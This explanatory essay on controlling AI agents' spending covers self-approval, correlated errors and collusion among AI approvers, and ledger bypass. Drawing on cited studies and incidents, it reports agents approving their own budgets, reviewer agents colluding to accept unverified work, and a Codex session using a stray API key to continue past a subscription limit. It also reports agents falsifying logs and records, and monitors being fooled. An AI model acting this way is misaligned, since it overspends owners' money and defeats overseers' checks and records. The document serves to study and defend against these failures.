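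These findings weaken the auditors' case without refuting it. Someone who spends eight seconds on a decision is still accountable for it, but that does little to prevent a bad purchase. Officials disagree about what to do. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that an adviser at U.S. Customs and Border Protection told an October conference that a human always has to be in the loop. A security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

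### Fewer, larger approvals

Supporters of human authorization reply that people are being asked to make too many decisions, and the wrong ones. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), which reports a discussion among companies' chief lawyers, recommends that companies delegate to agents as rigorously as they delegate authority to sign contracts. According to the paper, requiring approval at defined checkpoints is likely to remain workable for longer than requiring it for every action, as agents carry out longer tasks.

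Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Claude Code users refused only 3 percent of individual permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval. People seem to read a plan more carefully than one more request in a long series. The comparison is only suggestive, because users may reject a safe plan for being clumsy or incomplete.

Yan's results show that reducing the number of requests is not enough. Another group in the experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of those that went beyond the task, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is limited because participants saw only the requests that their own rules sent them, and Yan added some people to this group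 later without random assignment.

People set 81 percent of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. The laboratory's manager would therefore do better to approve 12 suppliers and have the harness refuse all others than to have it ask her about each new one. If the agent needs a thirteenth supplier, it can file a request for her to review with the others on Friday.

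An approval that covers more spending risks a larger loss. If the manager approved $2,000 for four weeks with no other limit, the agent could waste all of it on the first day. She could instead approve the four weeks together but keep the weekly cap of $500, which limits the loss in any week without adding a decision. Each approval should also name the purpose, the permitted payees and an end date, so that she has to review the account before the agent gets more money.

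The evidence for each decision should come from records that the agent doesn't control, as it did for the second pump. The request form can still include the agent's explanation, labeled as such, since the agent may know something that isn't in the ledger. For a large request, the manager can open the supplier's quote herself and compare it with the plan.

An owner can also use the tester study's method to check whether approvers are paying attention. Once a month, the system could show the manager a request for something clearly outside the plan, with no payment attached. If she approves it, she is probably receiving too many requests or too little information, and the owner can correct that before she approves a real request of this kind.

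### An operator working alone

Many people who run agents have no second manager or reconciler. A freelance designer whose agent buys stock images, fonts and computing time, for example, can keep the agent out of authorization, record-keeping and reconciliation, with a harness or supplier enforcing the cap and metering use. But she sets the cap, approves the exceptions and checks the bill herself, so nobody else will notice if she makes a mistake or stops checking.

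In its standards, known as the Green Book, GAO accepts that small organizations find it harder to segregate duties but does not accept cost alone as a reason to go without controls. It suggests compensating by adding levels of review for key processes, reviewing randomly selected transactions and their supporting documents, periodically counting assets, and checking supervisors' reconciliations. The current edition of the Green Book took effect with fiscal year 2026, and organizations outside the federal government may adopt it.

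The designer can adapt all four. For an extra level of review, she can wait until the next morning before raising a cap or adding a payee, then look at the request again. This is weaker than a review by someone else, but it at least keeps her from deciding on the spot while the agent waits. For the asset count, she can list the subscriptions, rented machines and prepaid credit that her suppliers show and compare the list with the ledger, which would reveal a machine that is running but unrecorded. Once a quarter, she can pay an outside bookkeeper to check her reconciliation.

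Random checks take little time and work better than they may seem to. Suppose the agent makes 40 purchases in a month, four of them are wrong, and she checks ten at random against the receipts. The chance that she misses all four is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30

so she has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one purchase is wrong, the chance falls to 25 percent, so she is likely to miss a single error in any given month but will probably find a repeated one before long. She has to choose the sample herself and get the receipts directly from the suppliers. An agent that chose the ten purchases, even without any intention to mislead, might pick the ones with the tidiest paperwork.

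These checks mostly find problems after the money has gone. The designer's best preventive control is probably a prepaid card that holds only one month's budget, with no automatic top-up. She should keep the login for adding money to the card on a device the agent cannot use, and have the statements sent to an email account it cannot read.

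## Whether a second AI counts as an independent party

When one employee has to approve another's purchases, the approver uses her own judgment and may notice a mistake the buyer missed. She also has something to lose if she helps him cheat. Neither safeguard is guaranteed when the approver is an AI agent. The laboratory's purchasing agent and its approver may run on the same model, follow instructions written by the same person, and share the goal of finishing the experiment. The case for dividing duties among agents depends on how independent they are of each other.

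Even among people, separated duties fail when the people cooperate. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own organizations. One person acting alone committed 51 percent of the frauds, with a median loss of $55,000. Pairs committed 18 percent, with a median loss of $125,000, and groups of three or more committed 31 percent, with a median loss of $324,000. The ACFE thinks losses are larger when more people take part, partly because groups can get past controls that would stop one person.

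The figures cover only discovered frauds, and larger schemes may need more people, so the figures don't measure how many employees the controls deterred. Employees who commit fraud do risk their jobs, since 68 percent of the perpetrators lost theirs after the investigation. An owner can shut down an agent that approves bad purchases, but its replacement will probably run on the same model.

### Agents that approve their own spending

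In the simplest arrangement, the agent alone decides whether to spend more. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments with this arrangement and some alternatives. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that agents need them.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 fix software bugs with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Its prompt included a running count of used and remaining tokens and a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither token use nor success rates changed noticeably. Grading the agents on how few tokens they used made no difference either. The researchers then added a tool for requesting a larger budget, but the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns.

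This is a little surprising, because Liu and colleagues' web-search agents did better when they could see how many tool calls they had left. Ramp Labs argues that a visible budget helps only when other software tracks it and plans around it. In any case, an owner can't assume that an agent will economize just because it can read its balance.

The researchers next stopped the agent at its limit and made it choose whether to continue. The agent approved its own extra spending 97 percent of the time when approval was the default, and 79 percent of the time when the prompt presented approval and denial neutrally. The 18-point difference comes from the wording, which has no bearing on whether the work deserved more money. Some approvals may have been correct, since more tokens would have let some tasks succeed. But the agent had little reason to refuse, because refusing meant abandoning a task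 it had been told to finish.

Ramp Labs also points out that the agent was judging its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem by asking ten models to rate the same action in different settings. In one, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared as part of the model's own earlier output, or the model rated it in the same response that produced it.

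Models were often more lenient when the setting made an action look like their own. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it gave a working fix a higher score than a faulty one in about 99 percent of comparisons. The rate fell to 92 percent when it rated the code in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Most of the drop came from higher scores for faulty code. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw.

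Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving it more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and much weaker or absent when another model had. An owner who tests an approver only on other models' work could therefore miss the bias.

The laboratory can avoid most of this leniency by having the approver review each purchase in a new conversation, even if both agents use the same model. Khullar and colleagues tested fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long-running work is less certain. They also cite earlier research in which models preferred their own writing because it was familiar, and a new conversation may not remove that preference.

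### What a separate controller could judge

Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a separate model, which it called the controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the controller received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own progress.

The researchers built 100 cases in which the agent had run out of tokens. With a larger budget, the agent would succeed in half of them and fail in the other half. If the controller approved more tokens, it scored 1 point when the task succeeded and 0 when it failed. Refusing always scored half a point. If the probability of success is *q*, approving scores *q* points on average, so the controller should approve only when *q* is above 1/2. A controller that approved everything, refused everything or flipped a coin would be right about half the time.

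The table shows the percentage of correct decisions by six controller models, depending on what information they had.

| Information | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | 56 | 49 | 65 | 54 | 55 | 67 |
| Workspace and average success rate | 52 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Workspace and true probability | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
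| Workspace and good advice | 98 | 84 | 100 | 98 | 64 | 90 |
| Workspace and bad advice | 6 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 52 | 34 |

The workspace-only condition tests whether a model can tell from the work itself if more money is likely to help. On 100 cases, coin flips would usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly better than chance. Ramp Labs writes that four of the six controllers approved almost every request, but its breakdown by type of case implies that each controller approved between 53 and 59 percent of the cases.

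Telling the controllers that about half of such tasks succeed had little effect, because it gave them no way to distinguish one task from another. When they had the true probability for each task, all six made every decision correctly, so they could do the arithmetic and follow the scoring rule. They lacked a good estimate of whether the work would succeed.

In the last two conditions, the researchers tested how far a controller defers to someone else by adding a short recommendation from "a colleague" that was always right in one condition and always wrong in the other. With bad advice, GPT-5.4 Mini was right in only 6 of the 100 cases, although it had the same evidence as before. Opus 4.6 changed least, partly because it tended to approve regardless of the advice. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly.

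In the laboratory, the purchasing agent's explanation could act as this kind of advice. A manager can reasonably read the explanation if the request form labels it as the agent's own. A label may not be enough for an AI approver, so it would be safer to leave the explanation out.

These results come from one type of coding task and from models that are no longer the most capable. A newer model may predict better which tasks will succeed, but it would not necessarily be less deferential. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate controller without advice, yet its accuracy fell from 67 to 34 percent when the advice was bad.

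### The chance that both approvers are wrong

Suppose two approvers each pass a bad request with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, both pass it with probability *p*². If they tend to make the same mistakes, the probability is higher. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they always fail together.

For yes-or-no errors with equal probabilities, the correlation is

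r = (P(both pass) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging this gives

P(both pass) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1, the chance that both approvers pass a bad request is 1 percent when *r* = 0. When *r* = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The second approver then reduces the risk from 10 percent to 5.5 percent, though the owner may have expected 1 percent.

The same calculation applies when there is only one approver, because the purchasing agent already made a judgment when it filed the request. If it filed a bad request by mistake, the chance that the approver makes the same mistake is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), or 55 percent with the same figures. An approver that would catch 90 percent of bad requests in general would catch only 45 percent of those the purchasing agent filed by mistake.

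Recent studies of AI judges suggest that correlations this high are common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

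Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those.

The table applies these correlations to two approvers that each pass 10 percent of bad requests.

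| Source of the correlation | r | Both pass a bad request |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Leading models paired with smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
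| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

The judges in these studies were not approving purchases, so the percentages are illustrations. The correlation for spending decisions could be lower or higher.

Using models from different companies helped little. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. Kohli found a slightly lower correlation across families than within them, but the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate.

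Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one gave much more independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models were also wrong about a third of the time. When two approvers have different error rates, the formula becomes

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The leading models in the test were wrong 11 percent of the time on average. At that rate, two leading models from different companies would both be wrong in about 5.3 percent of cases, and a leading model and a smaller one in about 4.8 percent. Using the weaker model as the approver would therefore reduce shared errors only slightly, and it would also refuse many reasonable purchases.

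Adding more approvers soon stops helping. A group of *n* judges with average correlation *r* provides about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli's nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a multiple-choice test. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

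People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimated that groups of human judges provided about twice as much independent evidence as the models did, but were still far from fully independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting errors vary in size, so the yes-or-no formula doesn't apply to them, but this comparison also suggests that people's mistakes are less correlated than models' mistakes.

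### Agents that stop checking each other

Agents can make correlated errors without cooperating. Collusion is a separate problem, in which each party stops acting as a check on the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behavior and its effects, without implying that agents have human-like intentions. This definition is useful for a resource account because the owner loses the check whether or not the agents meant to remove it.

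In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. The rules required them to see a complete record of how their partner had done the work before accepting it. The agents had no way to send a complete record, so they were supposed to reject everything, but they earned a reward for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it. Over time, many pairs began to accept work without the required evidence. Cahyono reports that an earlier study of the same situation by Shi and colleagues found this in 94 percent of runs across ten models.

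Accepting sound work under an impossible rule is not fraud, and Cahyono considers it a reasonable adaptation at first. The concern is that the habit outlasted the rewards. Cahyono told 45 pairs that had developed the habit, 15 for each of three models, that the rewards had ended. The pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56 percent of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs that had never received a reward did not do this. GPT-6 Luna's pairs had also developed the habit without making an explicit agreement, so an auditor who searched their messages for one would have found nothing.

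Replacing one agent in each pair only partly worked. Without a reward, the new agent followed the rule, but the old one often continued to accept unverified work. When the reward continued, the habit returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the replacement used a different model.

Penalties were also unreliable. Cahyono tried deducting points for unverified approvals and sending a message that named the violation. This reduced joint acceptance to 19 percent of rounds for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 82 percent for DeepSeek and 86 percent for Gemini. So an owner can't assume that a penalty will deter an agent the way the risk of dismissal may deter an employee.

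Two changes worked much better. Erasing both agents' memories after the rewards ended stopped the behavior in every pair, and letting the agents send complete records also worked. The researcher then gave one agent in each pair faulty work to review, and the reviewers accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that owners should check whether approvers can follow their instructions. If the laboratory requires an invoice before approval but the supplier sends one only after payment, the approver must either block every purchase or learn to ignore the rule.

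The experiment used one type of task and included only pairs that had already developed the habit, so the percentages don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary work. *PROVE* (2026), which trains agents to avoid this kind of collusion, measures it by applying fixed rules to the record of each interaction, so it doesn't rely on another model to decide whether two models have colluded.

### When responsibility is spread across a team

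Two approvers can also fail because each leaves the problem to the other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to find at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

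The teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases found by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share found by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

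On the sepsis task, diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they did find a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Single agents had an average advantage of 24 points across the five models, which shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behavior appeared on the news task but explained the gap there less clearly.

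Adding review did not consistently restore the behavior of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Using a group chat or telling every coder to take personal responsibility didn't consistently work either.

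In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams close to single-agent behavior on most models. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation also worked well for Opus 4.1, which had shown a clear gap. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, and none of the tasks had agents approving payments.

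A laboratory could adapt this by making one approver responsible for whether each purchase fits the approved plan. The approver would need access to the plan and the power to refuse a payment. It should not have the safety lead's broad power to change files, because those files could include the ledger or the spending limit.

Diffused responsibility can also remove most of the benefit of a second approver. Suppose one careful approver passes 10 percent of bad requests. If the owner adds another and each relies on the other to check, each might pass 30 percent. Even if their errors were completely independent, together they would pass 0.3² = 9 percent, almost as many as the one careful approver.

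### How much independence an owner can restore

Supporters of divided duties can reply that these problems come from dividing the duties badly. They would run the approver on a different model, give it separate evidence and prevent it from communicating with the purchasing agent. The studies support some of these measures more strongly than others.

The case for using a different model is the weakest. A different model reduces the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but so does a new conversation with the same model. It lowers error correlation only slightly when both models are highly capable, and in Cahyono's experiment it often didn't stop collusion from returning. Using a different model may still be worthwhile because it is easy to set up, but it doesn't make the approver independent.

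There is better support for giving the approver good evidence from a source the purchasing agent doesn't control. Ramp Labs' controllers decided perfectly when they had an accurate probability, and Cahyono's agents rejected nearly all the faulty work when they could read the full record. In the laboratory, an AI approver could use the same records, including the supplier's quote, that the manager sees with a request for a higher cap.

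Even with this protection, both agents may rely on the same wrong figure if the supplier's quote is wrong. The studies by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues can't show how far separate evidence would reduce correlated errors, because all the judges in each test saw the same material.

Cutting off communication should help against collusion if the approver also keeps no memory between requests. In Cahyono's experiment, deleting only the agents' past messages ended the behavior with GPT-6 Luna, reduced it to 45 percent of rounds with Gemini, and had no effect with DeepSeek. The laboratory could start the approver with an empty memory for every request. The approver would then miss patterns across purchases, but the harness could provide the relevant ledger entries each time. These measures would not prevent mistakes that two models make separately for the same reason.

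However the models are arranged, an AI approver lacks the personal stake that a human approver has. It is therefore best suited to refusing purchases that the harness would otherwise allow. If it could also raise the spending cap, one mistake shared by the purchasing agent and the approver would be enough to remove the limit. If the harness enforces the cap, the same mistake can waste only what remains in the account.

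An owner can measure how independent a particular pair of approvers is. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find shared mistakes. The laboratory could give both approvers the same 200 bad requests, none of which would trigger a payment. Suppose each approves 20 of them, so *p* = 0.1. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 2 of the same requests. If they both approve 11, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. If they both approve 19 or 20, the second approver adds almost no protection.

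## Whether the account sees everything the agent spends

Even if an owner gives an agent no permission to edit the ledger, the account can still be wrong, because the ledger only adds up what the meter records. The total leaves out anything the agent spends by a route the meter doesn't cover, and it is out of date until each charge arrives. This is a problem for all three views of how to keep duties apart, because the harness, an approving agent and a human manager all rely on the same balance.

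### Work that continued on another bill

In July 2026 a developer who posts as dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each with instructions to keep working until its share was finished. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which limits how much a customer can use in a given period. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), the developer's account, reports that when one session reached the limit, Codex displayed a notice saying to buy more credits or try again on July 25. Nobody bought credits, but the work continued because the session had written programs that sent the images and videos to OpenAI's API, which OpenAI bills separately by the token. The programs used a key from the settings file of the developer's own app.

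OpenAI's billing records show 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on July 19, costing about $453. Codex's log contains none of these requests because separate programs made them. The developer found them on the billing dashboard. Google also billed for some of the work, since the same file held a key to its Gemini models.

The developer had set a monthly spending limit of $600 with OpenAI, with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, and a $600 cap on automatic card payments. Spending in July still reached $812.47. Without that one day, the total would have been about $360. The developer concludes that the limit worked as a notification and did not stop the spending, but doesn't accuse OpenAI of a malfunction.

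This description comes from one customer, though the developer backed it with billing records and parts of the session's transcript. The order of events is a little uncertain, but it makes no difference to the resource account. The developer writes that the session created the programs after reaching the limit, but the limit notice comes last by line number in the transcript excerpts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such requests as API use, and OpenAI later said it was reviewing the case.

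The session's instructions ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the API, which the developer had never planned to use. Another forum member wrote that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost." The subscription limit authorized the use of one resource account, but the API key gave the session custody of a second account, which had no cap for agents.

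The developer first reported that the key was in the session's working folder, then corrected this to the project's main folder, several levels higher. Giving an agent its own subfolder therefore doesn't remove its custody of keys stored elsewhere on the machine. The owner has to keep billable keys where the agent's login can't read them, such as in the harness. A supplier can also restrict a key to requests from the app's own server, so that an agent on a developer's computer couldn't use it.

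### Going around the account and falsifying it

Nobody had to falsify a record in the Codex case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has some evidence on how often agents falsify records. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), overreach includes acquiring or using resources that an agent was not meant to have, and deception includes erasing evidence. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

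The catalogue's count of 44 matches the one that The Decoder, a technology news site, gives for METR's report of May 2026, so the catalogue does not include the incidents that AI developers disclosed from July onward. Two of those incidents involved altered records.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. At least 96, or about 7 percent, contained false records of what the agent had done. The falsifications they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to erase earlier entries by July 13, when the study period ended. Agents could edit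 some logs in their own workspace, but the investigators used separate transcripts. They warn that more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

The second incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. The institute discovered the incident because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, which the agent's edits did not affect. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) dates the incident to the summer and Anthropic's disclosure of its own review to October 23, so cases like this can take months to become public.

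None of these reports describes an agent altering the ledger of its own spending, so bypassing the ledger appears to be more common so far. A plausible reason is that an agent needs only a working key to bypass the ledger, but needs access to the protected ledger itself to falsify it.

The reports don't show how much more common it is for agents to bypass the account than to falsify it, because people notice the two at different rates. Spending outside the account usually produces a bill that someone has to pay, while a successful falsification removes the evidence. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but suppose people notice and report 80 percent of bypasses and only 5 percent of falsifications. If they reported 40 bypasses and two falsifications, the actual numbers would be 50 and 40, a ratio of 5 to 4 rather than the 20 to 1 in the reports.

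How METR collected its cases adds to the uncertainty. It chose 18 from its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting, and took 21 from documents Anthropic had published about its models. Companies shared only two privately. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Larger collections have similar gaps. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) covers the July figures from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, which had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by then. An incident enters that database only if someone notices it, recognizes its importance and posts about it on X, and most people who do so are software developers. Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic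 and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September.

The lack of successful erasures on METR's list also doesn't prove that existing monitors would prevent them. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR adds that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. An owner has good reason to remove stray keys first, since agents are known to use them, but this evidence doesn't justify leaving the ledger unprotected.

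### Charges that arrive after the money has gone

Even if the meter covers every route, the ledger is wrong until it learns of the latest spending. If an agent can spend at most *r* dollars an hour and the figures arrive *t* hours late, then

overshoot ≤ r × t

For example, an agent that spends $20 an hour can exceed its cap by up to $60 if the figures are three hours old. The lag *t* must also include the time it takes to stop the agent once the figures arrive.

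An agent can run up large cloud charges before its operator notices. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, an experimental network run by hobbyists. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large rented machines and several other services, then deployed the same set repeatedly, which multiplied the charges. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

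This bill was for machines and network services, so a meter that counted only tokens would have missed it. Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026), from a company that sells such controls, notes that tools for tracking AI costs generally measure calls to models. An owner needs to either meter the machines an agent rents or deny it permission to rent them.

The DN42 story comes from Lan Tian, a network operator there, and from statements by the agent's operator. The message that reported the bill also asked for donations, so the figures warrant some caution. Waxell points out that nobody knows whether the agent's operator had set up a budget alert, so the case shows what can happen without an effective control, but not that an existing alert failed.

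An alert might not have helped much. AWS typically updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours and warns customers that costs can pass a threshold before a notification arrives. If the $6,531.30 accumulated evenly over 24 hours, the agent was spending about $272 an hour, or $2,177 to $3,266 between updates. The billing data behind those updates may be older still, because AWS promises only to refresh it at least once a day.

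An owner can reduce the overshoot by shortening the lag. AWS records an agent's request for a new machine within minutes, but the cost can take up to a day to appear. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day after attackers stole its keys. At an even rate, that is about $583 an hour. An alert based on a full day's billing data would have come after the whole $14,000 had been spent, but an alert on the requests, followed by a shutdown within ten minutes, would have limited the loss to about $97.

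Updating spending figures more often can cost money. When the data company Snowflake let customers refresh their budgets every hour, it warned in *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) that this setting would increase computing costs. The alternative is to lower *r*, the maximum rate at which the agent can spend. An agent that is allowed to start only small machines spends less before anyone notices, even if the billing data arrives late.

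Much of the lag may come from the person who receives the alert. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a Codex agent that got stuck reviewing the same data while its owner was traveling. OpenAI charged the card $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. This was slower than the DN42 agent's spending, but the total had nearly reached $500 by the time Albergotti noticed.

An automatic cutoff would stop spending without waiting for a person to react. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, wants services to stop at the limit by default instead of sending a warning email. Google Cloud introduced caps on some services in July, and in September AWS began offering a limited number of customers a monthly limit that pauses a project. Spending can still exceed a hard cap if the service compares the limit with figures that are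 several hours old.

### Reserving money before a call

A very short lag can also let several agents that share an account exceed its cap. Suppose the laboratory has $10 left for analysis, and five helper agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and makes a call that costs $8. Together they spend $40, which is $30 too much, although each read the balance correctly.

The single-step check that protects shared purchases can prevent this too, if the harness reserves the money before each call and settles the actual cost afterwards. It calculates the available amount as

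available = cap − settled use − reservations

It approves a call only if the available amount covers the call's maximum possible cost. The table assumes that the laboratory has already used $90 of a $100 cap.

| Event | Settled use | Reservations | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five helpers ask for $8 each | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| The harness reserves $8 for the first | $90 | $8 | $2 |
| The harness refuses the other four | $90 | $8 | $2 |
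| The first call ends and costs $5 | $95 | $0 | $5 |

If no call costs more than its reservation, settled use cannot exceed the cap. One of the refused helpers can now ask again for a call that costs up to $5.

The cost of a model call isn't known in advance, because it depends on the length of the answer. The harness can limit the cost by setting a maximum length. Suppose the supplier charges $4 per million tokens for input and $20 per million for output. A call with 50,000 input tokens and at most 20,000 output tokens can cost up to $0.20 + $0.40 = $0.60, so the harness reserves that amount. If the answer uses only 5,000 tokens, the call costs $0.30 and the harness releases the other $0.30. A rented machine has no maximum cost until someone sets an end time, so the harness must shut it down when the reservation runs out.

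Reservations have drawbacks too. If most answers are much shorter than the maximum, the harness will turn away calls that the account could have afforded. A crash can leave money reserved for a call that has already ended, and the harness has to check with the supplier before releasing the money.

Microsoft ran into a version of the shared-balance problem while building TokenOps, which tracks the total cost of the model calls that agents make for one task. In an early test, a research agent and a summarizing agent shared a $2 cap, but each ran in its own process and counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger. Before each call, TokenOps compares the call's highest possible cost with what remains of the cap, and after the call it records the actual cost.

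TokenOps lets users choose how strictly to apply the shared count. By default, each agent reads a local copy, which is fast, and the system sends the actual cost to the shared ledger just after the call. Under the strict setting, the system reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a trip across the network. Reading the ledger would not have been enough to stop the five helpers, so a strict check also has to place a reservation.

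Whether the local copy is good enough depends on the size of the calls. Suppose five agents make calls of up to $0.60, and each agent's copy leaves out at most one call by each of the others. The copy can then overstate the remaining budget by up to 4 × $0.60 = $2.40. The agent's own call can cost another $0.60, so the agent can safely proceed while its copy shows at least $3. An owner with a $500 cap could use local copies for nearly the whole week and switch to strict checks for the last $3. With Microsoft's $2 cap, these five agents would need strict checks from the start.

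In 27 test runs, Microsoft's controls reduced the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of runs that finished under the cap from 67 to 96 percent. The sample is small, and the controls also save money by switching agents to cheaper models and trimming their prompts. The test did not establish whether the cheaper answers were as good. TokenOps wraps the software that an agent uses to call models, so it counts only the calls that go through the wrapper. It would have missed the calls that the Codex session's extra programs made directly to the API.

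### Reconciling with the supplier's bill

To find spending that the meter missed, the owner needs a record from someone else. The reconciler can use the following procedure:

1. List every supplier that can charge the owner. Start from card and bank statements and from the suppliers' own lists of active keys, because the ledger may omit the account that matters.
2. Get each bill directly from the supplier, using a login or mailbox that no agent can access.
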